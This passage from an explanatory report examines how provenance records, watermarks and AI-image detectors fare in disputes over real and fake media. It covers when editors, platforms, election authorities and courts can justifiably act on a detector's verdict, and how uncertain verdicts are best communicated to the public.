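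Only 20 of the 60 cases justified high confidence in the file's origin. In all 20, either the manifest was present and passed every check, or the watermark led to a stored manifest whose hash matched the file. This is a count of cases and does not show how often a check succeeds. Young and colleagues expect most files to have no provenance information until C2PA is more common.

Both situations require the hash to match. A picture that X or WhatsApp has recompressed will generally fail that test, even if its watermark is still readable and the stored manifest is found. The checker then knows that the picture is related to a signed original, but not whether somebody altered it on the way. A fingerprint match doesn't rule out such a change, because a small edit can alter a picture's meaning without changing its fingerprint.

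Young and colleagues would therefore show the public only high-confidence results and leave the rest to forensic investigators. That would prevent some false accusations, but people who check a viral copy would usually see nothing.

#### Cameras are harder to trust than data centres

The study's high-confidence results depend on secure servers, which suit AI companies that want to label their output. Disputed photographs mostly come from cameras and phones, where the guarantees are weaker. Young and colleagues conclude that a conventional offline device, such as a camera, can't support high confidence unless its signing system runs in a protected part of the hardware.

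The owner of an ordinary computer can replace or modify any program on it, including one that writes provenance records, so a record can contain false statements and still have a valid signature. Young and colleagues consider the problem fairly tractable on phones, where Android and iOS can report whether somebody has tampered with the signing software. Some expensive cameras also have secure chips, but cheap ones generally don't.

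If someone steals or misuses a signing key, the authority can revoke the certificate, but this helps only if checking tools update their lists. Certificates can now also state how secure the signing product is, but in January 2026 there was no agreed way to show this to viewers. A record from a weak device could therefore look as reassuring as one from a secure server.

### The three methods in a breaking dispute

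The table compares the methods as they stood in late 2026.

| | Detector | Watermark reader, such as SynthID | Signed C2PA record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question it addresses | Does the file resemble known AI-made ones? | Does the file contain a mark from a participating AI tool? | Who signed which statements about this file, and has anybody changed it since? |
| Typical error | Genuine files flagged and fakes missed, at rates that vary with the material | No mark found in AI-made files, or a correct mark on a lightly edited photograph | No record on genuine files, or false statements from a mistaken signer or weak device |
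| Coverage | Almost any file, but less reliable on compressed or unfamiliar material | AI output from four companies on Google's public site | Files from participating cameras, programs and AI companies, until a platform removes the record |
| Use in a breaking dispute | Available at once, but often weak evidence | Strong evidence of AI use if it finds a mark, almost none if it doesn't | Strong evidence of source if the record is intact, almost none if it is missing |

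A signed record is most useful to the person who holds the original file. A news agency whose photograph is disputed can publish the signed original alongside the compressed copies, and anyone can check the signature. If Erfan Kouchari's camera had signed his Tehran photographs, he could have published the originals to answer the claim that AI had generated them. A full record would also have listed his heavy processing, which he might then have had to defend too.

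Young and colleagues go further and call a digital signature on the original the only trustworthy protection against claims that a real file is fake. That seems too strong, because the café's own photographs were good evidence that Netanyahu's video was real, without any signature. A signature from his office would have added little, since it would have proved only that his office released the video, which nobody disputed. A camera's signature might have helped, but the video had a jump cut, so viewers would also have needed the editing history.

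For the same reason, a signature does little to settle disputes about a government's honesty. The White House could have put a valid signature on its altered picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong.

Detectors remain useful where there is no mark or record, as with forgeries from open-source models. Young and colleagues speculate that Microsoft's own detectors could be about 95% accurate on known generators when nobody is trying to fool them. They also note that people trust a better detector more, so its remaining mistakes do more harm.

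### Labelling laws and what platforms show

Governments have begun to require these marks. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires generative AI providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that machines can detect them, as far as technically feasible. Fines can reach 3% of global revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The transparency rules came into force in early August 2026, according to Mondaq's *When AI transparency tools might endanger human rights*. Google signed the accompanying code of practice in July, and OpenAI says its commitments under the code include a goal of extending such signals to text.

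California's AI Transparency Act extends to later stages of the provenance chain. Young and colleagues gave the timetable below in January 2026, when lawmakers were still amending the act.

| From | Who | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | Providers of generative AI | Put a hidden disclosure in AI-made or altered media, offer users a visible one and provide a free public checking tool |
| January 2027 | Large online platforms | Detect provenance data that follows recognised standards, keep it where feasible and show it to users |
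| January 2028 | Makers of cameras, phones and recorders for sale in California | Let users attach provenance data to what they record |

The platform duty could do the most for disputed media, because it targets the removal of records. But Young and colleagues warn that "recognised standards" could include older kinds of metadata with no signature, which anyone can edit. A platform might then show a false date or location as if it were as reliable as a signed record. They also criticise the requirement that disclosures be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", because no current method can guarantee that against a skilled opponent. Even beginners can easily remove visible labels.

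None of these duties will stop a forger who uses an unmarked open-source model, so the laws can make honest companies' output easier to recognise without preventing the worst cases.

Platforms display provenance in very different ways, and Young and colleagues think the inconsistency confuses people. In 2026 Meta announced plans to show Content Credentials on Instagram for photographs taken on supported Google Pixel phones, according to Windows Report's *Google Expands AI Verification Tools Across Gemini, Search, Chrome, and Pixel*. These would tell users that a picture came from a camera, which is nearly the reverse of Meta's 2024 "Made with AI" labels, which warned users about pictures that might not have come from one.

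### Witnesses who cannot safely sign

Confirming camera photographs through provenance records can cast suspicion on genuine photographs that lack one. Suppose that a share *c* of genuine photographs reach viewers with an intact record and that fakes never do. A missing record is then 1 / (1 − *c*) times as common among fakes as among genuine photographs. At 5% coverage the ratio is about 1.05, so a missing record is almost no evidence that a photograph is fake. At 90% coverage the ratio is 10, and a missing record would raise the probability that a photograph is fake from 10% to about 53%.

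That reasoning would be sound for a professional agency whose cameras all sign their pictures, but badly wrong for a villager with an old phone or anyone in a region where few devices support C2PA, because a missing record there is as normal for a genuine photograph as for a fake. Viewers scrolling through a feed are unlikely to allow for this. Young and colleagues expect people to grow more sceptical of media without records as the records spread, and they mention that footage of atrocities might suffer. World Privacy Forum describes one camera maker that planned to offer the feature only to selected media outlets, which would need a separate licence.

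Some witnesses could sign but have good reason not to, because provenance data can include the place, time, device and, through add-on identity systems, the person's name. A technical expert who tested C2PA on an election observation mission warned in the same review of "the threat of persecution through metadata", since it can identify a particular smartphone and its owner. The coalition's own documents describe the danger of governments issuing digital certificates to all citizens, which could then be "used to enforce suppression of speech or to persecute journalists". WITNESS returned to the subject in July 2026 with *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, which uses scenarios involving journalists, human rights defenders and filmmakers.

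In its assessment of possible harms, C2PA (2024) replies that using the standard is voluntary and that no step requires sensitive information. Since version 2.0, released in January 2024, statements defined by the standard itself cannot include explicit personal details. A separate working group now handles identity statements for creators who want credit. The coalition also advises companies to let creators see a record's contents before signing, and delete copies of it from online storage.

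These are sensible protections, but the coalition can't force companies or governments to respect them. World Privacy Forum also notes that a creator can remove location data from a record but not the list of actions performed on the file, and that the record will show that information was removed and usually what kind. An official who sees that a protest video once included a location has learned something about the person who filmed it.

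Better cryptography could reduce the conflict between provenance and privacy. Paquin (2026), in *Privacy for C2PA signers*, describes approaches ranging from signing under a pseudonym to full anonymity. One example is a photographer who documents human rights abuses and wants to show an affiliation with an agency such as Reuters without revealing which of its photographers took the picture.

That would protect the photographer and give viewers a name they can judge. A bystander who films the same abuse has no agency to name. If the bystander's phone is secure enough, an anonymous signature from it could show that a genuine device recorded the footage. Viewers would still need other witnesses, other cameras or an expert to learn where it was filmed and what happened.

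## When should a detector's verdict be allowed to decide anything?

Editors, moderators and judges have to act on disputed files, most of which reach them without a signed record or a readable watermark. What they should do depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would cause, as well as on how likely the file is to be fake. An editor who thinks a photograph is 70% likely to be fake has good reason to ring the photographer, but would be reckless to call it fake in print.

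### Weighing the two mistakes

Let *p* be the probability that an item is fake, given the detector's verdict and everything else the decider knows. Calling a genuine item fake does an amount of harm *A* (for accusation), and treating a fake as genuine does an amount *M* (for miss). Correct decisions do no harm. Calling the item fake then has an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *A*, and treating it as genuine has an expected harm of *p* × *M*. Calling it fake is the less harmful choice when

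p > A / (A + M)

If wrongly discrediting genuine evidence is as bad as missing a fake, an item should be treated as fake only when the probability that it is fake exceeds 50%. If discrediting genuine evidence is nine times as bad, the threshold is 9 / (9 + 1), or 90%.

Bayes' rule then gives the likelihood ratio that a verdict needs to lift the probability over the bar:

ratio needed = (A / M) × (odds that the item is genuine before the test)

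If the initial suspicion is 10%, the odds that the item is genuine are 9 to 1, so raising the probability to 90% takes a ratio of 9 × 9 = 81. A flag from AI or Not, which had a ratio of 15 in the NewsGuard audit, would raise it only to 62.5%. If other evidence had already raised the suspicion to 50%, a ratio of 9 would be enough, and the same flag would meet the threshold.

Nobody can measure the harm of discrediting a real photograph of a massacre, but anyone who acts on a detector's verdict is implicitly guessing how that harm compares with the harm of missing a fake. Suppose an editor starts with a 10% suspicion that an image is fake. Publishing "fake" on AI or Not's flag alone makes sense only if a false accusation is at most 1.7 times as bad as a missed fake. ScamAI's flag raises the probability to about 18%, so publishing on that flag alone makes sense only if a missed fake is at least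 4.5 times as bad as a false accusation, which few editors would argue about a war photograph.

The bar also depends on the action. If a flag only prompts a phone call to the photographer, a false alarm wastes a few minutes. If missing a fake is nine times as bad as a wasted call, the bar for calling is 10%. A verdict can therefore justify starting an inquiry without being strong enough to settle it. If no inquiry is possible, a tool with a likelihood ratio of 15 can't change the decision of someone with a 10% suspicion and a 90% bar, whatever the result.

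### Making room for "undetermined"

The rule can lead to absurd decisions when the only possible answers are "genuine" and "fake". If a false accusation counts as nine times as bad as a missed fake, an editor would have to treat a photograph as genuine even when it was 85% likely to be fake. In practice, the editor would hold the picture back and say that its status is undetermined.

Answering "undetermined" also does some harm, *U*, which includes the staff time spent keeping the case open and the effect of leaving the public without an answer. "Fake" is then the best answer only if *p* is above 1 − *U*/*A*, and "genuine" only if *p* is below *U*/*M*. Between those thresholds, "undetermined" does the least harm.

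The table applies this to three items. The amounts of harm are invented, and *U* is 5 throughout.

| Item | Harm of a false accusation | Harm of a missed fake | Bar for "fake" with two answers | Bar for "fake" with three | "Genuine" only below | Ratio needed from a 10% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atrocity photograph | 90 | 10 | 90% | 94% | 50% | 81 with two answers, 153 with three |
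| Audio released on the eve of an election | 50 | 50 | 50% | 90% | 10% | 9 with two answers, 81 with three |
| Satirical clip | 2 | 1 | 67% | 67% | 67% | 18 either way |

Wrongly labelling a real atrocity photograph as fake helps the perpetrators and can permanently suppress evidence. Some people would put the ratio lower than nine to one, because a forged atrocity photograph can incite revenge.

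With the election recording, either mistake could sway voters before anyone could correct it. Because the two harms are equal, the two-answer rule would let fairly weak evidence decide the case, despite the high stakes. The third option fixes this by making the strength of evidence required depend on the size of the harms as well as their ratio.

Few people are misled by an obvious joke, so keeping the case open would do more harm than a wrong verdict in either direction. That changes if someone cuts the punchline and reposts the clip as news.

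"Undetermined" can also hurt a genuine picture, because people who want to dismiss it will say that experts could not confirm it. If the answer does 40 units of harm to a genuine atrocity photograph instead of 5, the range in which it is the best answer shrinks from 50–94% to about 89–91%. An organisation that uses this answer therefore has to word it so that it doesn't sound like a denial.

Detectors often need the option of returning an inconclusive result. According to WITNESS's *New Global Benchmark Sets Standard for Truly Effective AI Detection*, the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force got no reliable result in 36% of the cases it analysed, for reasons such as poor media quality and unrepresentative training data. anlen and Wojciak mention low-quality recordings from Nigeria, Uganda and Venezuela among the inconclusive cases.

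### Newsrooms

In a newsroom, a detector's flag should lead to more reporting. Fact-checkers told anlen and Wojciak that detectors are only one step in their work and that they often have trouble interpreting confidence scores. They also look for other footage of the same event, compare satellite images, work out when a scene was filmed, and talk to witnesses. Human judgment also catches errors in specialist tools. Before Ghana's last general election, experts noticed that one of the response force's own detectors had wrongly flagged a recording of the country's president.

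Leaked phone calls are the hardest case. There is no footage to compare them with, and a reverse search finds nothing, so fact-checkers may have little except a detector to rely on. The lack of other evidence doesn't make the detector's score any stronger, so it isn't a reason to let the score decide. If the ratio is below the threshold, the newsroom should report that it could not determine whether the call is genuine.

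Newsrooms set their own standards for when to act on a detector's verdict. A photographer whose picture a newspaper wrongly calls fake can ask for a correction or sue, but both usually take longer than the picture stays in the news. An appeal is therefore most useful before publication, when the editor can ask for the original file and the frames taken just before and after the disputed picture.

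### Platforms that label automatically

A platform can't contact every photographer, so it has to decide what an automatic verdict may do by itself. When 5% of items are fake, even a detector with a likelihood ratio of 18 gives slightly more false flags than true ones. A flagged item is then just under 50% likely to be fake, which is too low to justify an automatic label even if a false label were no worse than a missing one. The platform would do better to send flagged items to a human reviewer, which is justified at a much lower probability.

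An automated flag can limit a post's reach without anyone confirming it. Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board is fine with leaving manipulated content on Facebook* describes a manipulated protest video that about 100,000 people viewed. Meta's automated systems flagged it as potential misinformation and reduced its visibility for users outside the US. Fact-checkers never reviewed it because there were too many posts in their queue. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, agreed that the video could stay up but said it should have had a "High-Risk" label.

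#### A Hungarian politician and a label that never came

In November 2025, a Facebook page posted an eight-second clip that seemed to show Péter Magyar, then Hungary's main opposition leader, raging about automated campaign calls. The Oversight Board's *Board to Address AI-Generated Video of Politician Posted Before Hungarian Election* (2026) reports that more than 100,000 people viewed the post and 209 users reported it over the next three weeks. Meta sent one of those reports for review, and an automated decision found no violation. No fact-checker rated the clip at the time. The user whose report was reviewed then appealed to the Board.

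The facial expressions and speaking style in the clip made it look AI-generated, so a detector would have added little. The dispute was over how much risk justifies a label. Meta told the Board that the clip would not have merited one because the user posted it well before the April 2026 election and seemed to intend it as comedy. Meta therefore thought it unlikely to create "a particularly high risk of materially deceiving the public".

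Nearly half of the roughly 3,000 reactions were laughing ones, which gives Meta's view some support. But people can laugh at a politician's outburst because they think it is real, and the caption claimed the clip showed why Magyar had walked out of a real television interview. EFCSN (2026), a network of European fact-checkers, argued in a comment to the Board that Meta's bar is too high and that a label should apply whenever there is a reasonable risk of misleading a significant part of the public. The cost rule supports the fact-checkers here, because an informative label on a joke does little harm. The bar for adding a label should therefore be far lower than the bar for removing a post.

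The Board never ruled on the case. It announced the case on April 23, eleven days after Magyar's party won the election. On May 12, it said it had dropped the case, which a panel had already begun deliberating, because the user had deleted the post. A user can therefore end a review by deleting the post. The Board can't hear every appeal, and Meta must respond to its policy recommendations within 60 days but doesn't have to follow them.

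According to AInauten's *The Oversight Board says Meta needs new rules for AI-generated content*, the Board also overturned Meta's refusal to put a high-risk label on an AI-made video of destroyed buildings in Haifa that had more than 700,000 views. In May 2026, the Board took up a Facebook album. Meta's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026) describes its contents as an apparently AI-made video of a Labour politician, protest footage with apparently AI-made sound, and an image that seems real. A single "AI-generated" label on the album would fit the first item, only part of the second, and not the third.

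### Election authorities

An election authority may be able to order a recording removed from the internet, so its mistakes can be worse than a newsroom's. In 2024, Brazil's electoral court banned deepfakes from campaign material, and South Korea's election law began banning them in the 90 days before a vote. Under such a ban, a finding that AI made a clip can decide whether voters are allowed to see it.

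Detectors are least reliable on the recordings where an authority would most want to use them. In its comment to the Oversight Board, WITNESS describes suspected fake phone calls that the response force examined in connection with elections in Bolivia and Iraq in 2025. Such calls combine several of the conditions that make detectors unreliable.

An authority knows months ahead who the candidates are, so it can prepare. Some detectors compare a recording with verified samples of one person. According to anlen and Wojciak, these tools adapt to whoever the user needs to check, and their accuracy may depend on how many samples the user provides. They did not help in the case of a Venezuelan journalist who had little public material, but candidates for national office give speeches often. An authority could collect good samples of every candidate, test the tool on phone-quality copies of them,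 and publish the error rates before the campaign starts.

When that tool flags a recording, the authority should ask whoever released it for the original and ask the candidate for an account of where they were, before it considers ordering removal. If the order is wrong, no later appeal can give voters back the days when they could not hear a genuine recording, so the person who posted it needs a hearing before the order takes effect. The case for a high bar for removal is stronger where the authority answers to the governing party.

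A detector's verdict adds little when the publisher of some election material has all but admitted that it is AI-generated. During the Hungarian election campaign, the official account of the governing party, Fidesz, posted a video of a girl mourning her father, supposedly sent to fight in Ukraine. The caption read, "This video may be an AI video, but war is truly horrific!" WITNESS cites the video as evidence that a label doesn't remove a video's influence.

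### Courts

Courts have the most developed procedures for questioning evidence, but no US federal rule deals specifically with deepfakes. To show a jury a video, a party normally needs only enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that the video is what the party claims, such as testimony from someone who knows the events. The federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has spent three years considering whether that is still enough. Its *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) sets out two drafts.

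Draft Rule 901(c) covers items that the opposing party says were fabricated with generative AI. The opponent would have to present evidence from which a reasonable person could find that the item was fabricated this way. If the opponent did so, the party offering the item would have to convince the judge that it was more likely than not authentic.

The draft uses the same standard, "more likely than not", in civil and criminal cases. This 50% threshold treats wrongly admitting an item and wrongly excluding one as equally bad. That is defensible in a civil case, where the jury can still reject an item after the judge admits it. It fits less well when the disputed video is a defendant's alibi, because wrongly excluding it could help to convict an innocent person.

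The draft's weak point is the evidence it requires from an accuser. In the NewsGuard audit, at least 40% of the genuine photographs were flagged by one or more of the five detectors. A lawyer could run several free tools and show the judge only the result that helps. If the judge accepted it, the side with a genuine photograph would have to prove its authenticity, perhaps by hiring an expert, while the accuser had spent only a few minutes. Under the committee's explanatory note, a witness's word will not ordinarily be enough at that stage, since a witness may sincerely believe that a deepfake is real. That makes sense for a friend who recognises a voice, but much less for the person who held the camera.

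Draft Rule 707, which covers output that a party admits came from AI, could be part of the remedy. It would hold such output to the reliability standards for expert testimony when nobody offers an expert to support it. The revised version would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system works, but in exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. According to the note, judges should consider whether the system has been validated in circumstances similar to the case, whether independent bodies have evaluated it, and whether its output can be reproduced.

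A detector that works well on old holiday snapshots would do badly on that list if the disputed item were a compressed war video. However, Rule 707 covers evidence presented at trial. Whether an accuser has shown enough to justify an inquiry is a preliminary question, and judges deciding those are mostly not bound by the evidence rules, so they would apply the list to a detector screenshot only if they chose to.

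Neither draft is close to becoming law. In May 2026 the committee decided not to seek a new round of public comment on the revised Rule 707, and to hold Rule 901(c) in reserve in case judges need it. It planned to consult technical experts on both that autumn. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that Rule 707 would not take effect for more than three years, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project.

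The main reason for waiting is that judges rarely face disputes over deepfake evidence. Only 15 of 931 judges surveyed (1.6%) had done so, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026), though that count can't include fakes that nobody challenged. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that critics of Rule 707 also feared it would catch routine evidence such as surveillance footage and geolocation data, and that the cost of experts would favour rich litigants.

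Judges can already limit false denials. The committee's note cites a New York case in which a lawyer told the jury, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". The judge overturned the verdict that the lawyer's side had won. The note also cites a 2019 appeal ruling that a trial judge had properly excluded a demonstration of how easy it is to fake a text message, because nothing connected it to the messages in the case. Parties can appeal such decisions, which is a stronger remedy than anyone has against a newsroom or a platform.

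Canada has chosen guidance over new rules of evidence. Mach (2026), in *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines*, reported in October that updated guidelines aim to help federal judges deal with AI tools and deepfakes.

### What would make a detector worth consulting

WITNESS's TRIED benchmark, short for Truly Innovative and Effective AI Detection, is the most detailed attempt to say what a useful detector looks like. anlen and Wojciak based it on the response force's cases and on interviews with its experts and the fact-checkers it had helped. It has six criteria:

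- The tool works on the compressed, noisy material that people really share.
- It explains its results and its limits.
- The people it is meant for can afford it and use it.
- It performs fairly across languages, regions and skin colours.
- Its makers keep it up to date and withdraw it when they stop.
- It fits in with other ways of verifying a file.

Developers score their tool by answering a checklist. A "yes" earns three points, and a "no" earns one if the developer justifies it. The maximum is 177, and a tool that scores above 143 is considered "truly effective".

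Several items fit the cost rule. A tool should avoid labels such as "real" and "fake", point to the part of the file that looks synthetic, and give useful information even when it can't reach a conclusion. Pointing to a region is especially valuable because a person can then look for an innocent explanation, as the experts did when a tool reacted to the edge of Netanyahu's coffee cup. If the person finds none, the flag is better evidence than a score alone.

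But the cost rule also needs a likelihood ratio for material like the disputed item, and the TRIED score doesn't guarantee one. The four checklist items that come closest cover testing on real-world deceptive content, documenting the results, checking accuracy against verified cases, and communicating errors clearly. A developer who got no points for any of them would lose 12 and could still score 165, well above the line for "truly effective". Developers also score their own tools. A high score is therefore no reason to act on a particular verdict, though TRIED is useful for building a better tool or choosing between two. It would be more useful for deciding whether to act on a verdict if a tool could not pass without published error rates on each kind of material it claims to handle.

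### Who should be able to run a detector?

The best argument for open tools is that the people who most need them have the fewest alternatives. A reporter in a small newsroom may have an hour to judge a recording and no forensic expert to call. anlen and Wojciak describe how per-check or subscription fees shut such people out, and how some cheap tools raise their prices once many users depend on them. One fact-checker could not use a voice tool because it required programming in Python. The response force helps, but its experts donate their time, so it can't replace a tool on every reporter's phone.

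Open access also lets outsiders find a tool's mistakes. NewsGuard could audit five detectors because anyone can use them. When Gemini gave reporters at The Intercept contradictory answers about a watermark, they had to ask Google for an explanation and never got one.

People who want to restrict access to detectors can point to the harm that public tools have already done. Online detectors wrongly flagged a genuine video of Phyo Min Thein, the former chief minister of Yangon in Myanmar. Public detectors disagreed about a doctored picture in Mexico, and one called the original photograph manipulated. People can also try one tool after another until they get the result they want, and Iran's Tasnim news agency showed how easily a screenshot can be used as propaganda.

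Open tools also help forgers, who can keep cropping or shrinking a fake until it passes. anlen and Wojciak recommend that developers publish what a tool is for and what material it can handle, but not its exact training data or methods, because those details would help people evade it.

Restricting access to detectors would do less about screenshots of their results than its supporters hope. The heatmaps that people used to dispute Erfan Kouchari's Tehran photographs appear to have been invented, and much of the case against Netanyahu's videos came from a chatbot and from counting fingers. Restriction would not stop such claims, and it would remove the means of checking them. It would also give great power to the governments and few companies that could still run good detectors. Everyone else would have to trust them, even though the White House has posted a doctored picture of an arrest.

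The evidence favours keeping tools open but changing what they return. Nobody has counted how many reporters open tools have helped or how many readers screenshots of their results have misled, so this is a judgment about which harms are easier to reduce. A public detector could answer "undetermined" unless the evidence was strong, and link each result to a record of the file, the tool's version and its error rates on similar material. Anyone who saw a screenshot without the link would have a reason to ask for it.

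A detector set to flag very few genuine videos would often give no verdict. BitMind's, set to flag only 1% of genuine videos, caught just 24% of the fakes. A flag at that setting is 24 times as likely for a fake as for a genuine video, which raises a 10% suspicion to 73%, still short of the bar for an atrocity photograph. Reporters would need stronger tools and human experts for the remaining cases, and anlen and Wojciak want governments and leading companies to subsidise access for journalists and human rights groups. Press associations in several countries would be a better choice to decide who qualifies than the companies that sell the detectors or the governments whose conduct the footage may show.

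## How should an uncertain verdict be told to the public?

Many people first see a detector's verdict as a number in someone else's screenshot, without the tool's error rates or the other evidence. A number alone can change people's minds, even when it is wrong.

### What a bare percentage does to readers

In *Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds*, Groh, Epstein and colleagues (2021) showed people short videos of unknown actors and told them that half were deepfakes. Participants moved a slider to show how confident they were that each video was fake. They then saw a percentage from the model that had won a large detection contest, and could move the slider again. Paid participants judged 66% of the videos correctly before seeing the model's figure and 73% afterwards.

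The benefit depended on the model being right. On the 40 videos it classified correctly, participants' average accuracy rose by 10.4%. On the ten where it was wrong or undecided, accuracy fell by 2.7%. Accuracy fell much further when the model was confidently wrong. It gave a deepfake of Kim Jong-un a 2% chance of being fake, and correct answers fell from 56% to 34%. It gave a deepfake of Vladimir Putin an 8% chance, and correct answers fell from 70% to 55%. Participants had initially done better than the model on these two videos, perhaps because they could ask whether either leader would speak English like that. Seeing the model's percentage persuaded some of them to drop a sound judgment.

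People changed their answers in only 24% of trials, so they did not follow the model blindly. In the two worst cases, the model rated fakes as real, so those cases don't show how strongly a false alarm would affect someone watching genuine footage.

Journalists can make the same mistakes under deadline. The University of Mississippi's *Researchers Study How Deepfake Detection Tools Influence Journalists* (2024) describes a role-play study in which 24 US journalists worked through breaking-news scenarios with access to a detector called DeFake. The researchers worried that a wrong result could lead a journalist to publish a fake or dismiss a valid video.

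Fact-checkers find confidence scores hard to interpret. In interviews for Warren and colleagues' *Show Me the Work* (2025), one asked, "What does 65 versus 74 confidence mean?" An Indian fact-checker described being about 50% sure that something was AI-generated and feeling surer after a tool also indicated that it was. That is reasonable if the tool is rarely wrong on such material, but the score doesn't show whether it is. A Polish fact-checker said that a certainty score alone would make them more sceptical, and that they wanted a tool to give the reason it was only 70% sure, such as a specific weakness in the evidence.

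Ordinary readers can respond sensibly to percentages. In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025), 196 people saw percentage estimates for two machine-learning models and trusted the one with the better figures more. But detector scores often aren't the probabilities they appear to be. A very high score can also stop people from looking further. Biswas points out that moderation systems send doubtful items for human review, so a confident mistake may never reach a reviewer.

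### The same result in five formats

Suppose the detector AI or Not gives a disputed war photograph a score of 93%. A newsroom could report this in at least five ways. The table uses the tool's results from the NewsGuard audit.

| Format | What the public might read | What the reader still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | "93% AI" | How many files with this score are really fake |
| Yes or no | "AI-generated" | How often the tool is wrong, and whether AI invented the scene or only brightened it |
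| Verbal scale | "Probably altered with AI" | How sure "probably" is |
| Likelihood ratio | "This tool flags heavily altered war photographs about 15 times as often as untouched ones" | How suspicious the photograph was before the test |
| Written account | "One tool flagged this photograph. The same tool flagged 13 of 15 genuine pictures that had only light AI edits. The photographer has supplied the frames taken before and after." | Very little, if they read to the end |

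The likelihood ratio is the most exact of the short formats, but readers may mistake "15 times" for the odds that the photograph is fake. It belongs in the body of an article, next to an example of how much it would change a given initial suspicion.

Most fact-checks express certainty in words. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* examined how 112 checks by Full Fact did this. Of these, 33 were unequivocal that AI was involved, 13 used "almost certainly" or something close, and 66 used weaker phrases, such as "likely" or "possible", or did not assess the likelihood at all. None gave a number. People differ considerably in how they read words such as "likely", as van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) note in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. An outlet can reduce this problem by publishing a fixed scale that defines "very likely",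 for instance, as at least 95% sure.

#### Exact and vague uncertainty

Editors may worry that admitting any doubt will reduce their readers' trust in them. Van der Bles and colleagues tested this on 4,249 people in four online experiments. Participants read short texts containing a figure, such as the number of unemployed people in the UK. Some saw only the figure, while others also saw a range, such as "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000", or a sentence saying that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

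Pooled across the experiments, the vague sentence lowered trust in the figure by 0.55 standard deviations, while the range lowered it by 0.15. The sentence also slightly reduced trust in the people responsible for the figure (by 0.21), but the range had no significant effect on trust in them. Adding the word "estimated" didn't reduce trust, but only because readers didn't notice any uncertainty.

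The team then tested a numerical range on the live BBC News website, where 1,531 readers of an article on unemployment answered questions about it. Readers who saw "3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" thought the figure was less certain than readers who saw "3.9%" did, but they did not trust the figure, the statisticians or the journalist significantly less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result from 10,519 people shown COVID-19 statistics. A range slightly lowered trust in the number and had no effect on trust in its source.

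Verdicts on photographs differ from these statistics. An unemployment figure can be slightly too high, but a scene was either filmed or it wasn't, so an editor can't put a range around the answer. Exact statements probably still have an advantage over vague ones. "AI detectors can make mistakes" resembles the sentence that did the most harm. "This detector wrongly flagged one of 15 genuine war photographs" is as specific as a range, and tells the reader more.

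### Labels on some posts change belief in the others

Platforms mostly use the yes-or-no format, as a label. To measure its effects, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (*That's another doom I haven't thought about*, 2025) showed 24 simulated social media posts to 1,354 people in the US and the EU and asked whether each post's claim was true. Half the posts had AI-made images and half had human-made ones, and half the claims in each set were true. One group saw no labels. A second group saw "AI-Generated" on every AI-made image. In the third group, the label was missing from a third of the AI-made images and wrongly added to a third of the human-made ones.

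As intended, the labels made participants slightly more likely to reject false claims accompanied by AI images, raising the chance of rejection from 82.1% to 84.9%. But participants who saw labels were also less likely to believe true claims illustrated with AI images, and more likely to believe false claims illustrated with ordinary photographs. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones than participants who saw no labels.

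People relied on the label whether or not it was right. Participants shown wrong labels did worse on false claims paired with unlabeled AI images. The results for human-made pictures pointed the same way, but the difference was small enough to be chance. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a missed fake gains credibility on a platform that labels AI images, but weaker evidence about how much a wrong "AI-Generated" label hurts a genuine photograph.

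People who see labels on some posts may assume that the platform has checked the rest. Psychologists call this the implied truth effect, and *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes that it persists even after researchers explain the labelling policy to participants. Höltervennhoff and colleagues sensibly recommend that platforms teach users what labels mean, but a line on a help page saying that unlabelled posts may also be false will probably not be enough. People who post old footage with a new caption gain most from the effect, since no accurate AI label would apply to it.

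*Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) lists several recent studies that question labels on similar grounds, and adds that people may engage less with labelled posts, which gives creators a reason not to disclose AI use. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) tested the effect on text with a representative sample of UK adults. The half who saw an article labelled as AI-generated rated it as less accurate than the others did.

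A label can describe how an item was made or warn that it may mislead. According to the review of earlier work in *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), both kinds lowered belief in misleading posts, but labels about AI origin alone had little effect on whether people intended to engage with them. Warnings about harm were better at discouraging sharing. A detector can support at most the first kind of label, because the second requires someone to check the item's claim.

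### "No sign of AI" is not "authentic"

A fact-checker can sometimes prove that a video is fake with a single discovery, such as the genuine footage that a forger used as a template. But proving that a recording is real means ruling out AI generation, ordinary editing, an impersonator and a staged scene, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

In a leaked phone call, a senior Georgian clergyman, Archimandrite Dorote Yurashvili, appeared to withdraw his support for protests. Wojciak and anlen report that fact-checkers asked the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force whether AI had made the recording and whether the speaker was really Yurashvili. A detector that looks for traces of AI can address only the first question.

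Forensic teams approach the second question by comparing the voice with verified samples. In a case involving the Bolivian businessman Marcelo Claure, one team generated its own AI imitation of Claure and compared it with the disputed recording. In another, a linguist and native Spanish speaker helped confirm that a recording of Evo Morales was authentic by studying its speech rhythms and grammar. Both methods need scarce expertise, and voice comparison also needs samples that may not exist for less famous people.

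A public statement should therefore claim no more than the evidence supports. These four statements are easy to confuse:

- "This tool found no sign of AI" describes one test.
- "Experts found no sign of manipulation" covers more methods but leaves impersonation open.
- "The recording is authentic" needs positive evidence of who made it or who is speaking.
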